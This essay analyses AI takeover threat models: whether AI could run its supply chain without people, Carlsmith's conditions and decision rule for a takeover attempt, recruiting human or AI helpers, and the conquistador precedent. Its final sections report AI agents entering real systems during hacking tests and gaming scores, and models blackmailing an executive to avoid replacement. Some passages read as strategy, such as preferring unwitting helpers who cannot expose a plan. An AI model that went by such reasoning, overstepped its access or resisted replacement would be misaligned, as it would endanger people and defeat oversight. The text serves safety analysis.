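Its robots would first have to run power stations, mend power lines, replace failed parts in data centres and repair one another. For a while, the AI could run more copies of itself on the same chips by making its software more efficient. After that, its robots would have to make more chips, which involves mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and etching circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines. They would also have to build new data centres and power stations, and carry materials between sites. Over the longer run, the AI would have to find new sources of energy and raw materials as the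 old ones ran out, cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids.

Some of this work is much more urgent than the rest. The times below are rough guesses.

| Work | How soon the AIs would miss it |
|---|---|
| Running power stations and repairing the grid | Hours to weeks |
| Cooling data centres and replacing failed parts | Days to months |
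| Repairing and replacing robots | Weeks to months |
| Transporting fuel and spare parts | When local stocks ran out |
| Making chips | Years, as existing chips failed |
| Mining and refining materials for chips | Years |

Chip-making is probably the hardest job on the list, but the AIs could put it off the longest. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and the AIs could make no more, they would have 35 per cent of the original chips after ten years and 12 per cent after twenty. So AIs with a secure power supply might have a decade or more to learn to make chips, though fewer copies could run each year to work on the problem.

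Under Cotra's definition, the AIs must already have the machines in place. If humans died out while they were still building and maintaining the power stations, an AI that knew how to do the work might not get enough robots there in time. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay automation of the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. Cotra's reasons are that the industry is keen on new technology and that AI companies could buy or build the parts of the supply chain that moved too slowly.

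### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined three stages of automation by what would happen to an industry's output if the people disappeared. So far, output in every major industry would stop. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farming vastly more productive, but they would sit idle without people.

An industry reaches *adequacy* when its machines can produce anything at all without people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Chess is already like this, since human partners no longer help the best engines. The numbers here are invented and describe an industry that makes 100 units a day with both people and AI.

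| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 90 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 60 |
| Parity | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 110 | 5 |

Cotra applies these stages both to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI systems. Bare self-sufficiency requires slightly more than adequacy in production, because the AIs must make chips and robots at least as fast as the old ones wear out. Supremacy in production comes much later. She thinks that by then AI systems would run every country's military and could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

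That conclusion doesn't carry over to AIs that are barely self-sufficient. An AI population that could make 2 per cent of the industry's normal output might survive the death of every human, but it would be in a very weak position against living humans who had the other 98 per cent.

### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, and could happen within five. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

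Lee's scepticism comes largely from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots made by Starship were delivering lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown much larger since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that they needed too much maintenance and earned too little. He doesn't think the company lacked any major invention. He drew a similar lesson from self-driving cars. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

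These examples are a fair challenge to Cotra's "couple of years". But lunch delivery has thin margins, and an AI company that cannot get enough chips has much more reason to spend money on automation.

### Bad bodies or bad brains

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because the AI that controls them is poor. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more capable, as better software did for self-driving cars.

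Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. A robot can dance because dancing is largely a matter of physics, but picking up something fragile takes exactly the right amount of force. The human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that no existing sensors can record the signals people rely on, so developers have no data for teaching robots human touch. One reply is that robots could use different senses. A self-driving car's cameras are worse than human eyes in some ways, but the car also has radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

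Reports from 2026 give both of them some support. In *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), industry executives blame poor judgment, saying that the robots struggle when a task departs from its programmed routine. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes sewing-factory robots that separate pieces of fabric successfully 97 per cent of the time, but only for one type of product and one fabric. Wang (2026), in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, found that competition among Chinese suppliers was driving down the price of robot hands, but that makers had yet to prove that multi-fingered hands could do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost.

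Videos of robots are poor evidence either way. Cotra mentioned Google DeepMind's videos of robots coping with small changes in their surroundings as a sign of progress. Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do.

Robots' clumsy hands may not matter so much. Lee himself pointed out that if robots were cheap and reliable, people could redesign machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs. But an AI that had lost its human workers would have to do most of that work with the clumsy robots it already had.

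### How many robots there are

Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). In August, Counterpoint Research (2026) projected more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times the 16,000 installed in 2025 (Counterpoint Research, *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*).

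Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ. *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026, and the research firm IDC nearly 25,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments alone above 40,000. The firms may disagree about which machines to count as humanoid.

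Few of these robots do the work an AI population would need. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. In the first half of the year, manufacturing made up 13 per cent of the market and warehousing and logistics 5 per cent, which is about 4,000 robots on Counterpoint's count. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people. It also says China made 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, mostly fixed machines that do one job.

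This fits Lee's expectation that specialised machines will do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and leave the rest to a person, who might carry parts to the machine or fix it when it breaks. He therefore treats the number of humanoids as an early warning. If factories buy many robots but few humanoids, people are probably still essential to the work. Cotra would watch how much of the work machines take over, whatever they look like.

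### How long the robots last

A human body can work for 20 or 30 years with food, rest and medical care, and a cut finger heals by itself. Lee contrasts this with a prototype robot that might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

Hands seem to be the weakest part of humanoid robots. Peng (2026), in *人形机器人的寿命短板* ("The weak point in humanoid robots' lifespan"), quotes an engineer at the warehouse-robot company Geek+ who says a robot there has to grasp things 8,000 to 10,000 times a day. Hands from the leading makers last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, or one to two months at that rate. A manager at another company said some hands broke after lifting 5-kilogram loads about 50 times. The maker called this an isolated case and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests with a load. Simple two-fingered grippers hardly wear out, but they can't handle the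 wide variety of goods in a warehouse.

Some whole robots do better. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* describes an AgiBot G2 that loaded tablets into a testing machine on an electronics production line for 140 hours without a break and succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time. IIoT World gives its speed as 310 tablets an hour, which means it still failed about once every three hours, and somebody or something has to correct each failure. Agility Robotics' Digit robots have together worked more than 65,000 hours for customers. That is equivalent to one person working 2,000 hours a year for just over 30 years, so experience of how such robots age is still very limited.

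### Ten years of doubling

Cotra asked Lee whether they should simply extend the trend if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production doubled every year. If factories made 10,000 robots in the first year, annual production would reach 10.24 million ten years later. Starting from the 50,000 that Counterpoint projects for 2026, it would pass 10 million after eight years.

Making ten million robots a year may be possible, since the world makes roughly 90 million cars a year. But forecasters expect slower growth. If output doubled every year from 50,000, it would reach 800,000 robots in 2030, but IDC (2026) forecasts about 510,000. Omdia, another research firm, expects annual shipments to pass a million by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026).

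Lee replied that manufacturing costs fall fairly predictably as production grows, but that it is harder to predict when robots will become durable and easy to repair. The number of robots in service depends on both production and working life. This table starts from production of 10,000 robots a year and counts those still working after annual production has doubled ten times, assuming each robot lasts exactly the time shown.

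| Working life | Robots in service |
|---|---|
| One week | 0.2 million |
| One month | 0.9 million |
| Six months | 5 million |
| One year | 10 million |
| Two years | 15 million |
| Five years | 20 million |

While production is doubling every year, making robots last five years instead of two increases the total number of robots by only about a third, because most of them are new. Raising their lifespan from a month to a year multiplies the total by twelve. Once production stops growing, a long lifespan matters much more. At a steady 10 million a year, there would eventually be 100 million robots if each lasted ten years, compared with 10 million if each lasted one.

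Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people. Suppose the number is 20 million. A robot that ran all week would work about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so even at half a person's efficiency it could replace two people. About 10 million robots would then be enough, and ten doublings could supply that many if the robots lasted at least a year. This makes Cotra's forecast look less strange, but it assumes that robots could do every one of these jobs, which is the main thing Lee doubts. He envisions 100 million to a billion robots, and expects reaching that number to take 10 to 20 years from the first prototype with all the necessary abilities.

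Short lifespans are a bigger problem when robots have to build their own replacements. Suppose that making one robot takes 1,000 hours of robot labour, including the mining and the parts, and that robots can spend a fifth of their time on this. A robot that works round the clock and lasts a year would spend 1,752 of its 8,760 hours building robots, enough to make 1.75 replacements. One that lasts a month would make only about 0.15 of a replacement, so a population of such robots would collapse. A robot would have to last about seven months to replace itself.

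Repairs would improve these figures, because a robot with a worn-out hand needs only a new hand. The hands that broke after 50 lifts cost less than 10,000 yuan a pair, while Chinese humanoids typically sell for several hundred thousand yuan. But other robots would have to make the new hands in a factory and fit them.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine, and much of this knowledge isn't in any manual.

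Cotra gives two answers. Companies may train AI systems on this knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. Or AIs may become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The second answer depends on a large advance. Cotra wrote in January that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

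They also disagreed about how strong the profit motive is. Lee doubted that a chip plant would run much faster without people, because he supposed that machines already do most of the routine work and people mainly deal with unusual faults. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, can supply. Collier noted that a shortage of people with the right training had hindered attempts to expand production in America. Lee agreed that new plants would be profitable, but thought the shortage might be one of unwritten knowledge.

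TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that such knowledge can be transferred, though with difficulty. In 2023 the company delayed the opening of its first plant there by a year, citing a lack of skilled workers, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. The plant has since gone into production. But its American staff could learn from people who already knew the work, and there are no such people left in Lee's example.

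The timing of automation therefore matters a great deal to an AI. If companies automate their plants gradually, AIs can learn from the staff, make mistakes and ask questions. An AI that lost its human workers before then would have to work everything out while its existing chips wore out. Collier added that chip plants depend on thousands of less profitable products, and that companies have less reason to automate the production of these one by one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to deal with this problem. She compares them to language models, which learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained them on a wide range of text.

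### A few people wearing earpieces

An AI that wasn't fully self-sufficient might need very few people. Cotra imagines a thousand unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI tells them what to do. Millions of robots would do most of the physical work, and the people would do what the robots couldn't.

Lee agrees that something like this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, if people tolerated it. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the odd jobs are spread around the world. If a robot in a Chilean mine can do 99 per cent of the work, someone still has to be at that mine to do the rest. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about four full-time workers, so an industry with 50,000 such sites would need over 200,000 people even if each site needed only one at a time. Those workers would also need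 other people to provide their food, housing and medical care.

An AI could reduce the number of people it needed by closing the parts of the economy it had no use for. Much of the present economy exists to feed, clothe and entertain billions of humans. A smaller population of AIs might manage with far fewer mines and factories, though nobody seems to know how many. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole AI supply chain, count the people it needs and track how that number changes. She thinks a fall to thousands or hundreds would make a takeover much easier to imagine, because an AI might be able to coerce that many people or find that many willing to help it.

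### Doing without robots

Cotra also thinks AI could become self-sufficient without large robots if superintelligent systems developed tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. This route depends on the rapid invention that Yudkowsky expects, and Cotra says it is hard to be confident that its probability is very low.

Lee doesn't rule out AI keeping itself running without human labour, but thinks it might take decades. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. The human body may likewise have abilities, such as self-repair, that steel and plastic can't reproduce. Even Cotra's scenario begins with AIs directing both people and robots in laboratories, so AIs would still need human workers, though for a shorter time.

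### What RAND found about extinction

RAND reached a related conclusion when it asked whether AI could kill every human. Its report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. The researchers started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, could not rule out extinction by pandemic, and judged that deliberate heating could be a true extinction threat.

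In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the project, lists four things an AI would need to do to cause human extinction. It would have to aim for it, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people to support it. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail.

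The last requirement matters because people live in so many places. Even a disaster that killed nearly everyone would leave isolated communities, and the AI would have to keep acting against them after its own maintainers had died. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report predicts that in the pandemic scenario the infrastructure AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down" first. Even an AI indifferent to its own survival would have to keep running until it had finished.

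RAND's list also counts against an AI doing all this without human cooperation, because persuading or deceiving people is one of the four requirements. That requirement may be less firm than the need to survive without maintainers, since the report accepts, in discussing pandemics, that generally capable robots could replace human assistants. An AI with enough robots to do without maintainers might not need many other helpers either.

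### Ruling people without replacing them

Killing everyone is much harder than taking power. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* observes that an AI could rule without robots by enslaving people, but would need robots if no people were left. Cotra likewise considers it plausible that AIs could take over and keep firm control while still depending on humans for important physical work.

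Human rulers have always relied on other people's work. An AI government could do the same, paying power-station crews to stay in their jobs and punishing anyone who tried to shut the stations down.

Such an AI would remain vulnerable to its workers, and having fewer of them would not necessarily make it safer. It could watch a thousand people much more closely than 10 million. But if it relied on a thousand specialists it could not replace, a few dozen of them might be able to stop a chip plant by refusing to work, while a few dozen among 10 million would hardly matter.

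An AI could still need human labour long after taking power. If it took over in 2030 and Lee's median forecast is right, it would need human labour until about 2076, unless it could automate the economy faster than people would have. If Cotra is right, it would probably need people for less than six years.

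## Whether an AI would choose a route without human cooperation

An AI that could seize power and keep itself running without people might still prefer to use them, or might not try to seize power at all.

### What an AI would need in order to try

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists the conditions for a takeover attempt in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* (2024). He considers only rational attempts, which make sense given the AI's own aims and a fairly accurate view of its chances. Four conditions concern planning:

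1. The AI can search for plans, choose between them and carry them out.
2. Planning of this kind actually drives its behaviour. A language model might be able to write a good plan without choosing its own actions by planning.
3. It is coherent enough to finish what it starts. A plan fails if the AI later pursues some conflicting priority, much as people resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't.
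4. Its search includes plans for taking over, so it must know enough about the world to see that such plans exist and what it would gain from them.

To choose a takeover, an AI must also care about causing some outcome in the world, and care about a period long enough for the takeover to succeed and help bring that outcome about. For example, a takeover that needs a month would not help an AI that wants only to fetch coffee in the next five minutes.

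Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet most of these conditions, because an assistant that could run a company would need much the same abilities. He is less sure about the time horizon. Customers may want help with plans that last five years, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about the indefinite future.

An AI that met all six conditions could still decide against a takeover. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith illustrates the decision with an employee who considers stealing from her company by hacking its payment system.

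| Factor | What it means for an AI | The employee's version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How much it values its best peaceful alternative | Keeping her job and salary |
| Ambition | How much it values the power it would gain | $10 million, to spend while on the run |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way | Lying and stealing |
| Chance of success | How likely it thinks the attempt is to work | About 50 per cent |
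| Aversion to failure | How much it dislikes trying and failing | Being caught |

### Why it matters whether takeover is easy

The classic argument that a superintelligence would try to take over starts from "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with almost any goal. But an AI could find power useful and still prefer to do something else. Carlsmith says that Bostrom and Yudkowsky get past this difficulty by assuming that the AI could take over very easily, by many routes and with almost no risk of failure.

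On that assumption, most of the table no longer matters. The AI can ignore the consequences of failing. It can also get round its inhibitions, because with so many routes available it will probably find one that breaks none of its rules, at least as it understands them. Even a very slight ambition is then enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. This makes sense only if taking over takes almost no effort and carries almost no risk. If there were even a 1 per cent chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip, the plan would be much less attractive.

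If takeover is difficult, an AI's particular likes and dislikes become important. If it could succeed only by deceiving people or breaking into data centres, fairly crude training against deception and hacking might be enough to stop it. Similarly, an AI that would like to rule a flourishing world might not want to take over if doing so meant wrecking that world.

Mathematics has not settled whether AIs would seek power. Several theorems are meant to show that agents with a wide variety of goals will do so, but Thorstad raises five challenges to them in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, and raised this to more than 10 per cent a year later.

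### The chance of success an AI would need

Carlsmith gives no formula, but his factors fit a standard rule for choosing between a gamble and a safe option. Let *S* be the value of a successful takeover to the AI, *F* the value of a failed one and *B* the value of its best peaceful alternative. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F*. The AI should try only if this is greater than *B*, which means that

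*p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0 and the peaceful alternative 0.6. The attempt is then worthwhile for the AI only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If the AI dislikes failure as much as it likes success, so that failure is worth −1, the chance must be above 80 per cent. Inhibitions reduce the value of success. If the AI minded the necessary lying and killing enough to lower that value to 0.8, the 60 per cent threshold would rise to 75 per cent.

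| Value of the peaceful alternative | Threshold if failure is worth 0 | Threshold if failure is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 97.5% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 55% |
| 0 | 0% | 50% |

An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might be in one of the bottom two rows. If it expected the same outcome whether it failed or never tried, *B* would equal *F* and any chance of success would be enough reason to try. An AI that expected to grow stronger would have a reason to wait, because the peaceful alternative includes the option of trying later.

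People disagree a great deal about *B*, the value an AI places on its best peaceful alternative. One commenter on Carlsmith's post guessed that *B* would be very close to zero for an AI with aims unlike ours. Nobody can yet measure these quantities in a real system, and a real system may not weigh its options this way.

### What human helpers add and what they cost

People can do physical work that robots can't. They can also own property, sign contracts and hold office, and an order from a president carries authority that the same order from a computer program lacks. But anyone who helps an AI might refuse, report it or turn against it later.

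Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of taking over alone, and an 80 per cent chance with human helpers if none of them exposes the plan. Suppose also that each helper has an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing it.

| Helpers needed | Chance that none exposes the plan | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% |
| 10 | 82% | 65% |
| 15 | 74% | 59% |
| 50 | 36% | 29% |

If the AI will act only when its chance of success is at least 60 per cent, it will try with ten helpers but not with fifteen, and not alone. If it needs fifty, using them is no better than acting alone. Helpers may also want a share of the gains. If the ten demanded a tenth, success would be worth only 0.9 to the AI, its threshold would rise to 67 per cent and it would not try. However, the AI might plan to withhold their share.

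The risk of exposure depends heavily on how much the helpers know. A contractor who believes a job is ordinary has nothing to report. If each of fifty such people had a 0.2 per cent chance of exposing the plan, the chance of takeover would be 72 per cent. An AI that used people would therefore have reason to prefer many unwitting helpers to a few willing ones, who would know enough to betray it.

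An AI could instead recruit other AIs, but those with different aims would also want a share of the power. Human allies might ask for less. A politician may be content with wealth and high office, while another AI might want half of everything the winner could ever control.

Acting alone has disadvantages besides the lower chance of success. An AI that defeated humanity by force might destroy many of the factories and power stations it wanted, and would probably have to do more of the things its developers had trained it not to do. Acting alone looks best to an AI that already has capable robots, expects people to report it and doesn't mind violence.

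### The conquistadors and their allies

In the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century, small forces took power through other people. Kokotajlo uses these conquests in *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to argue that an AI would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor and gave orders through him. He later killed the emperor and took the capital in alliance with some Inca generals. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, but by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, often with local allies.

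Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology combined with diplomatic and strategic cunning, which the conquerors had learned from earlier expeditions. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to fight everyone at once. Others put more weight on disease, but Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies and that no plague helped Afonso.

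In the discussion of the talk, one participant cited the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* for the point that rival local peoples sought allies against one another, particularly against the strongest power nearby. On this view, the Tlaxcalans, who joined Cortés against the Aztecs, used the Spanish as much as the Spanish used them. The conquerors' reputation for cunning also rests partly on their own writing. Gardiner's student paper *The Aztec Empire* notes that Spanish accounts recast the conquest as a just war.

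This makes the precedent more worrying in one way. If the Spanish succeeded mainly because groups that were already enemies wanted their help, an AI might not need to be exceptionally persuasive. Governments and companies that are already competing would seek its help, as in the war between human factions that Kokotajlo imagines.

The conquests also show that alliances can go badly for either side. Some city-states joined Cortés and later abandoned him. Pizarro's men ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped, raised an army and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements before he gave up. Spain eventually broke its treaties with the people who had helped it and took control of the whole region.

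These cases are also the famous successes. Kokotajlo said in the talk that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died, and that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same. An AI reasoning from history would have to count the failed expeditions as well.

### The case for peaceful trade

In a comment on Carlsmith's post, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that even an AI with alien values would usually do better by obeying the law. It could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and spend the proceeds on whatever it liked, including a huge number of paperclips. A violent takeover would use up resources in a war and risk total defeat. Many other AIs would also oppose it because it would interfere with their own goals.

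Barnett thinks *B* is close to *S* in the decision rule. If an AI could lawfully obtain 95 per cent of what it would gain by conquest, and failure were worth nothing, conquest would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above 95 per cent. Making conquest easier wouldn't necessarily change the AI's choice, because an AI that could conquer more easily might also be able to earn more by trade.

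Barnett adds that people already live among powerful strangers who don't fully share their values, and those strangers rarely try to conquer them. This is true, but people are roughly equal in ability and each depends on many others for food and safety, while a self-sufficient AI would depend on nobody. Barnett's argument is much stronger for AIs that still need customers, suppliers and power stations.

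Another commenter replied that an AI could take control without violence or crime. It might spread an ideology that persuaded people to give up their power, or find a legal way to run industries that made the Earth uninhabitable. Barnett conceded that his argument did not cover people voluntarily handing over control. An irreversible handover would still be a takeover, and it would depend on human cooperation throughout.

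### Why humans and AIs might fail to make a deal

Lawful trade is attractive only if each side expects the other to keep its promises. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein examines this with a standard model from international relations. He assumes that AIs and humans have conflicting goals and broadly comparable power.

Suppose an AI and humans are dividing resources worth 1. A war would destroy a fraction *d* of them, and the AI would win with probability *p*. War is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI, so the AI prefers war if this is greater than its present share, *q*. Because war wastes resources, the two sides should be able to settle, just as two rival AIs might split the world between them.

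Goldstein gives three reasons why they might not manage it:

- **They may disagree about who would win.** Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the resources. If the AI and the humans each think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from fighting. No deal can give both sides that much, because the total would be 1.12. Nobody has fought such a war before, AI abilities are hard to measure, and people may not believe that an AI could fight them at all.
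- **The balance of power may be shifting.** A growing AI may have good reason to break a promise later, and people can see this in advance.
- **They may have no obvious limits to agree on.** Human armies sometimes spare cities and civilians because they want the same treatment in return. AIs may have neither, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. A small conflict could therefore become a total one.

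The shifting balance of power seems the hardest problem to deal with. Suppose the AI has a 20 per cent chance of winning a war now but will have an 80 per cent chance in two years, and war at either time would destroy a fifth of the resources. The AI promises to leave people 70 per cent of the resources permanently. Today both sides prefer this to war, which would give humans an expected 64 per cent and the AI 16 per cent. In two years, though, the AI could expect 64 per cent from war, more than twice the 30 per cent it agreed to accept. People who foresee this may attack while they are strong, and an AI that expects the attack may strike first.

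An off-switch creates the same problem. Humans might offer an AI generous terms for letting them keep the power to turn it off, but an AI that accepted would have no way to enforce those terms.

Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AIs property rights or even a territory of their own. Some of these would make peace more valuable to an AI but also make the AI more powerful. They would raise both *B* and *p* in the decision rule, so they could make conflict either more or less likely.

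Human allies would face this problem of trust too. A faction that helped an AI gain power would make it strong enough to ignore its promises to them. Allies who understood this would demand guarantees or refuse to help, which gives an AI another reason to rely on people who don't know what they are helping with.

### Why a ruling AI might leave people alive and working

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) considers what a misaligned and very powerful AI would do with people. He assumes it cares nothing for human welfare and wants something people produce, such as zinc. If humans can punish theft at a reasonable cost, the AI will buy the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to a rival that takes less, so the AI will limit what it takes.

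With no rivals either, it still has a reason for restraint. An AI that takes everything this year leaves people with little reason to produce next year. Let *S* now be what it gets by taking everything once, *s* what it gets in each later year after doing so, and *T* what it could get every year by taxing people moderately. Taxing is better if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

where *δ* is how much the AI values next year's income compared with this year's. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI will choose taxes as long as *δ* is at least two thirds. Thompson expects an AI that could live indefinitely to be very patient.

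Even an AI with a single chance to steal might hold back, because it can't steal what people haven't made yet. People could choose to produce only enough to live on until the AI paid them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival, and the AI cares little about the future.

The argument depends on people remaining worth more to the AI than the resources they use. Thompson notes that a superintelligence might leave zinc to humans so that it could spend its own time on harder problems. But people also use land and energy. If robots could use these to produce 60 a year once the humans were gone, *s* would be 60 instead of 10, and the AI would take everything no matter how patient it was. Thompson's reassurance therefore applies mainly to the period before machines can replace human workers.

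During that period, his patient AI is what he calls a "rational autocrat", which rules people and lives off their work.

Thompson also warns that giving AIs short-term goals could backfire, because a short-sighted AI would steal more. Carlsmith treats short-term goals as a reason for an AI not to seek power. The two claims are compatible because Thompson's AI already has the power to take what it wants, while Carlsmith is considering one that would first have to acquire that power.

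### What tests and incidents show about power-seeking

AI agents have repeatedly broken rules and entered computer systems without permission. There is much less evidence that they want lasting power.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. This is weaker reassurance than the size of the search suggests, because a Claude model might overlook misbehaviour by another Claude model.

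The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Because the internet access was intended, mistaking the real world for a simulation is a less convincing explanation here than in the earlier cases. Both the institute's tests and the four earlier ones ran without the safeguards that normally limit hacking by Anthropic's publicly released models.

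METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots incidents of this kind by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what its user intended. An agent could score highly on both scales while aiming only to finish its task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, were trying to get better test scores. On Carlsmith's list, such incidents are good evidence that agents can make and carry out plans, but poor evidence that their goals are long-term enough to make a takeover worthwhile.

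A test that Anthropic published in 2025 comes closer to power-seeking. Models worked as email agents at a fictional company and learned that an executive who was about to replace them was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and models from several other companies did so nearly as often. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. Still, this is one of the few tests in which a model chose how to resist its developers' plans, and it did so by putting pressure on a person.

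### Low risk because of limited ability

In Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its newer models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

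Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

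The decision rule suggests why good behaviour is hard to interpret while an AI's abilities are limited. An AI that wanted power but had little chance of winning it would do best to behave well, as a harmless AI would. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would seize power if it could. If such a model would pass a set of safety tests 95 per cent of the time, and a harmless model would always pass, a pass should lower that estimate only to about 9.5 per cent.

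This applies to an AI that estimates its chances well, which present agents often don't. The agents at OpenAI spent days trying to fool a judge that did not exist. A power-seeking AI with such poor judgement might well try to take power too early and fail, which would warn people. Better judgement would make such a warning less likely and help the AI choose its helpers.

The limits on ability may not last long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.
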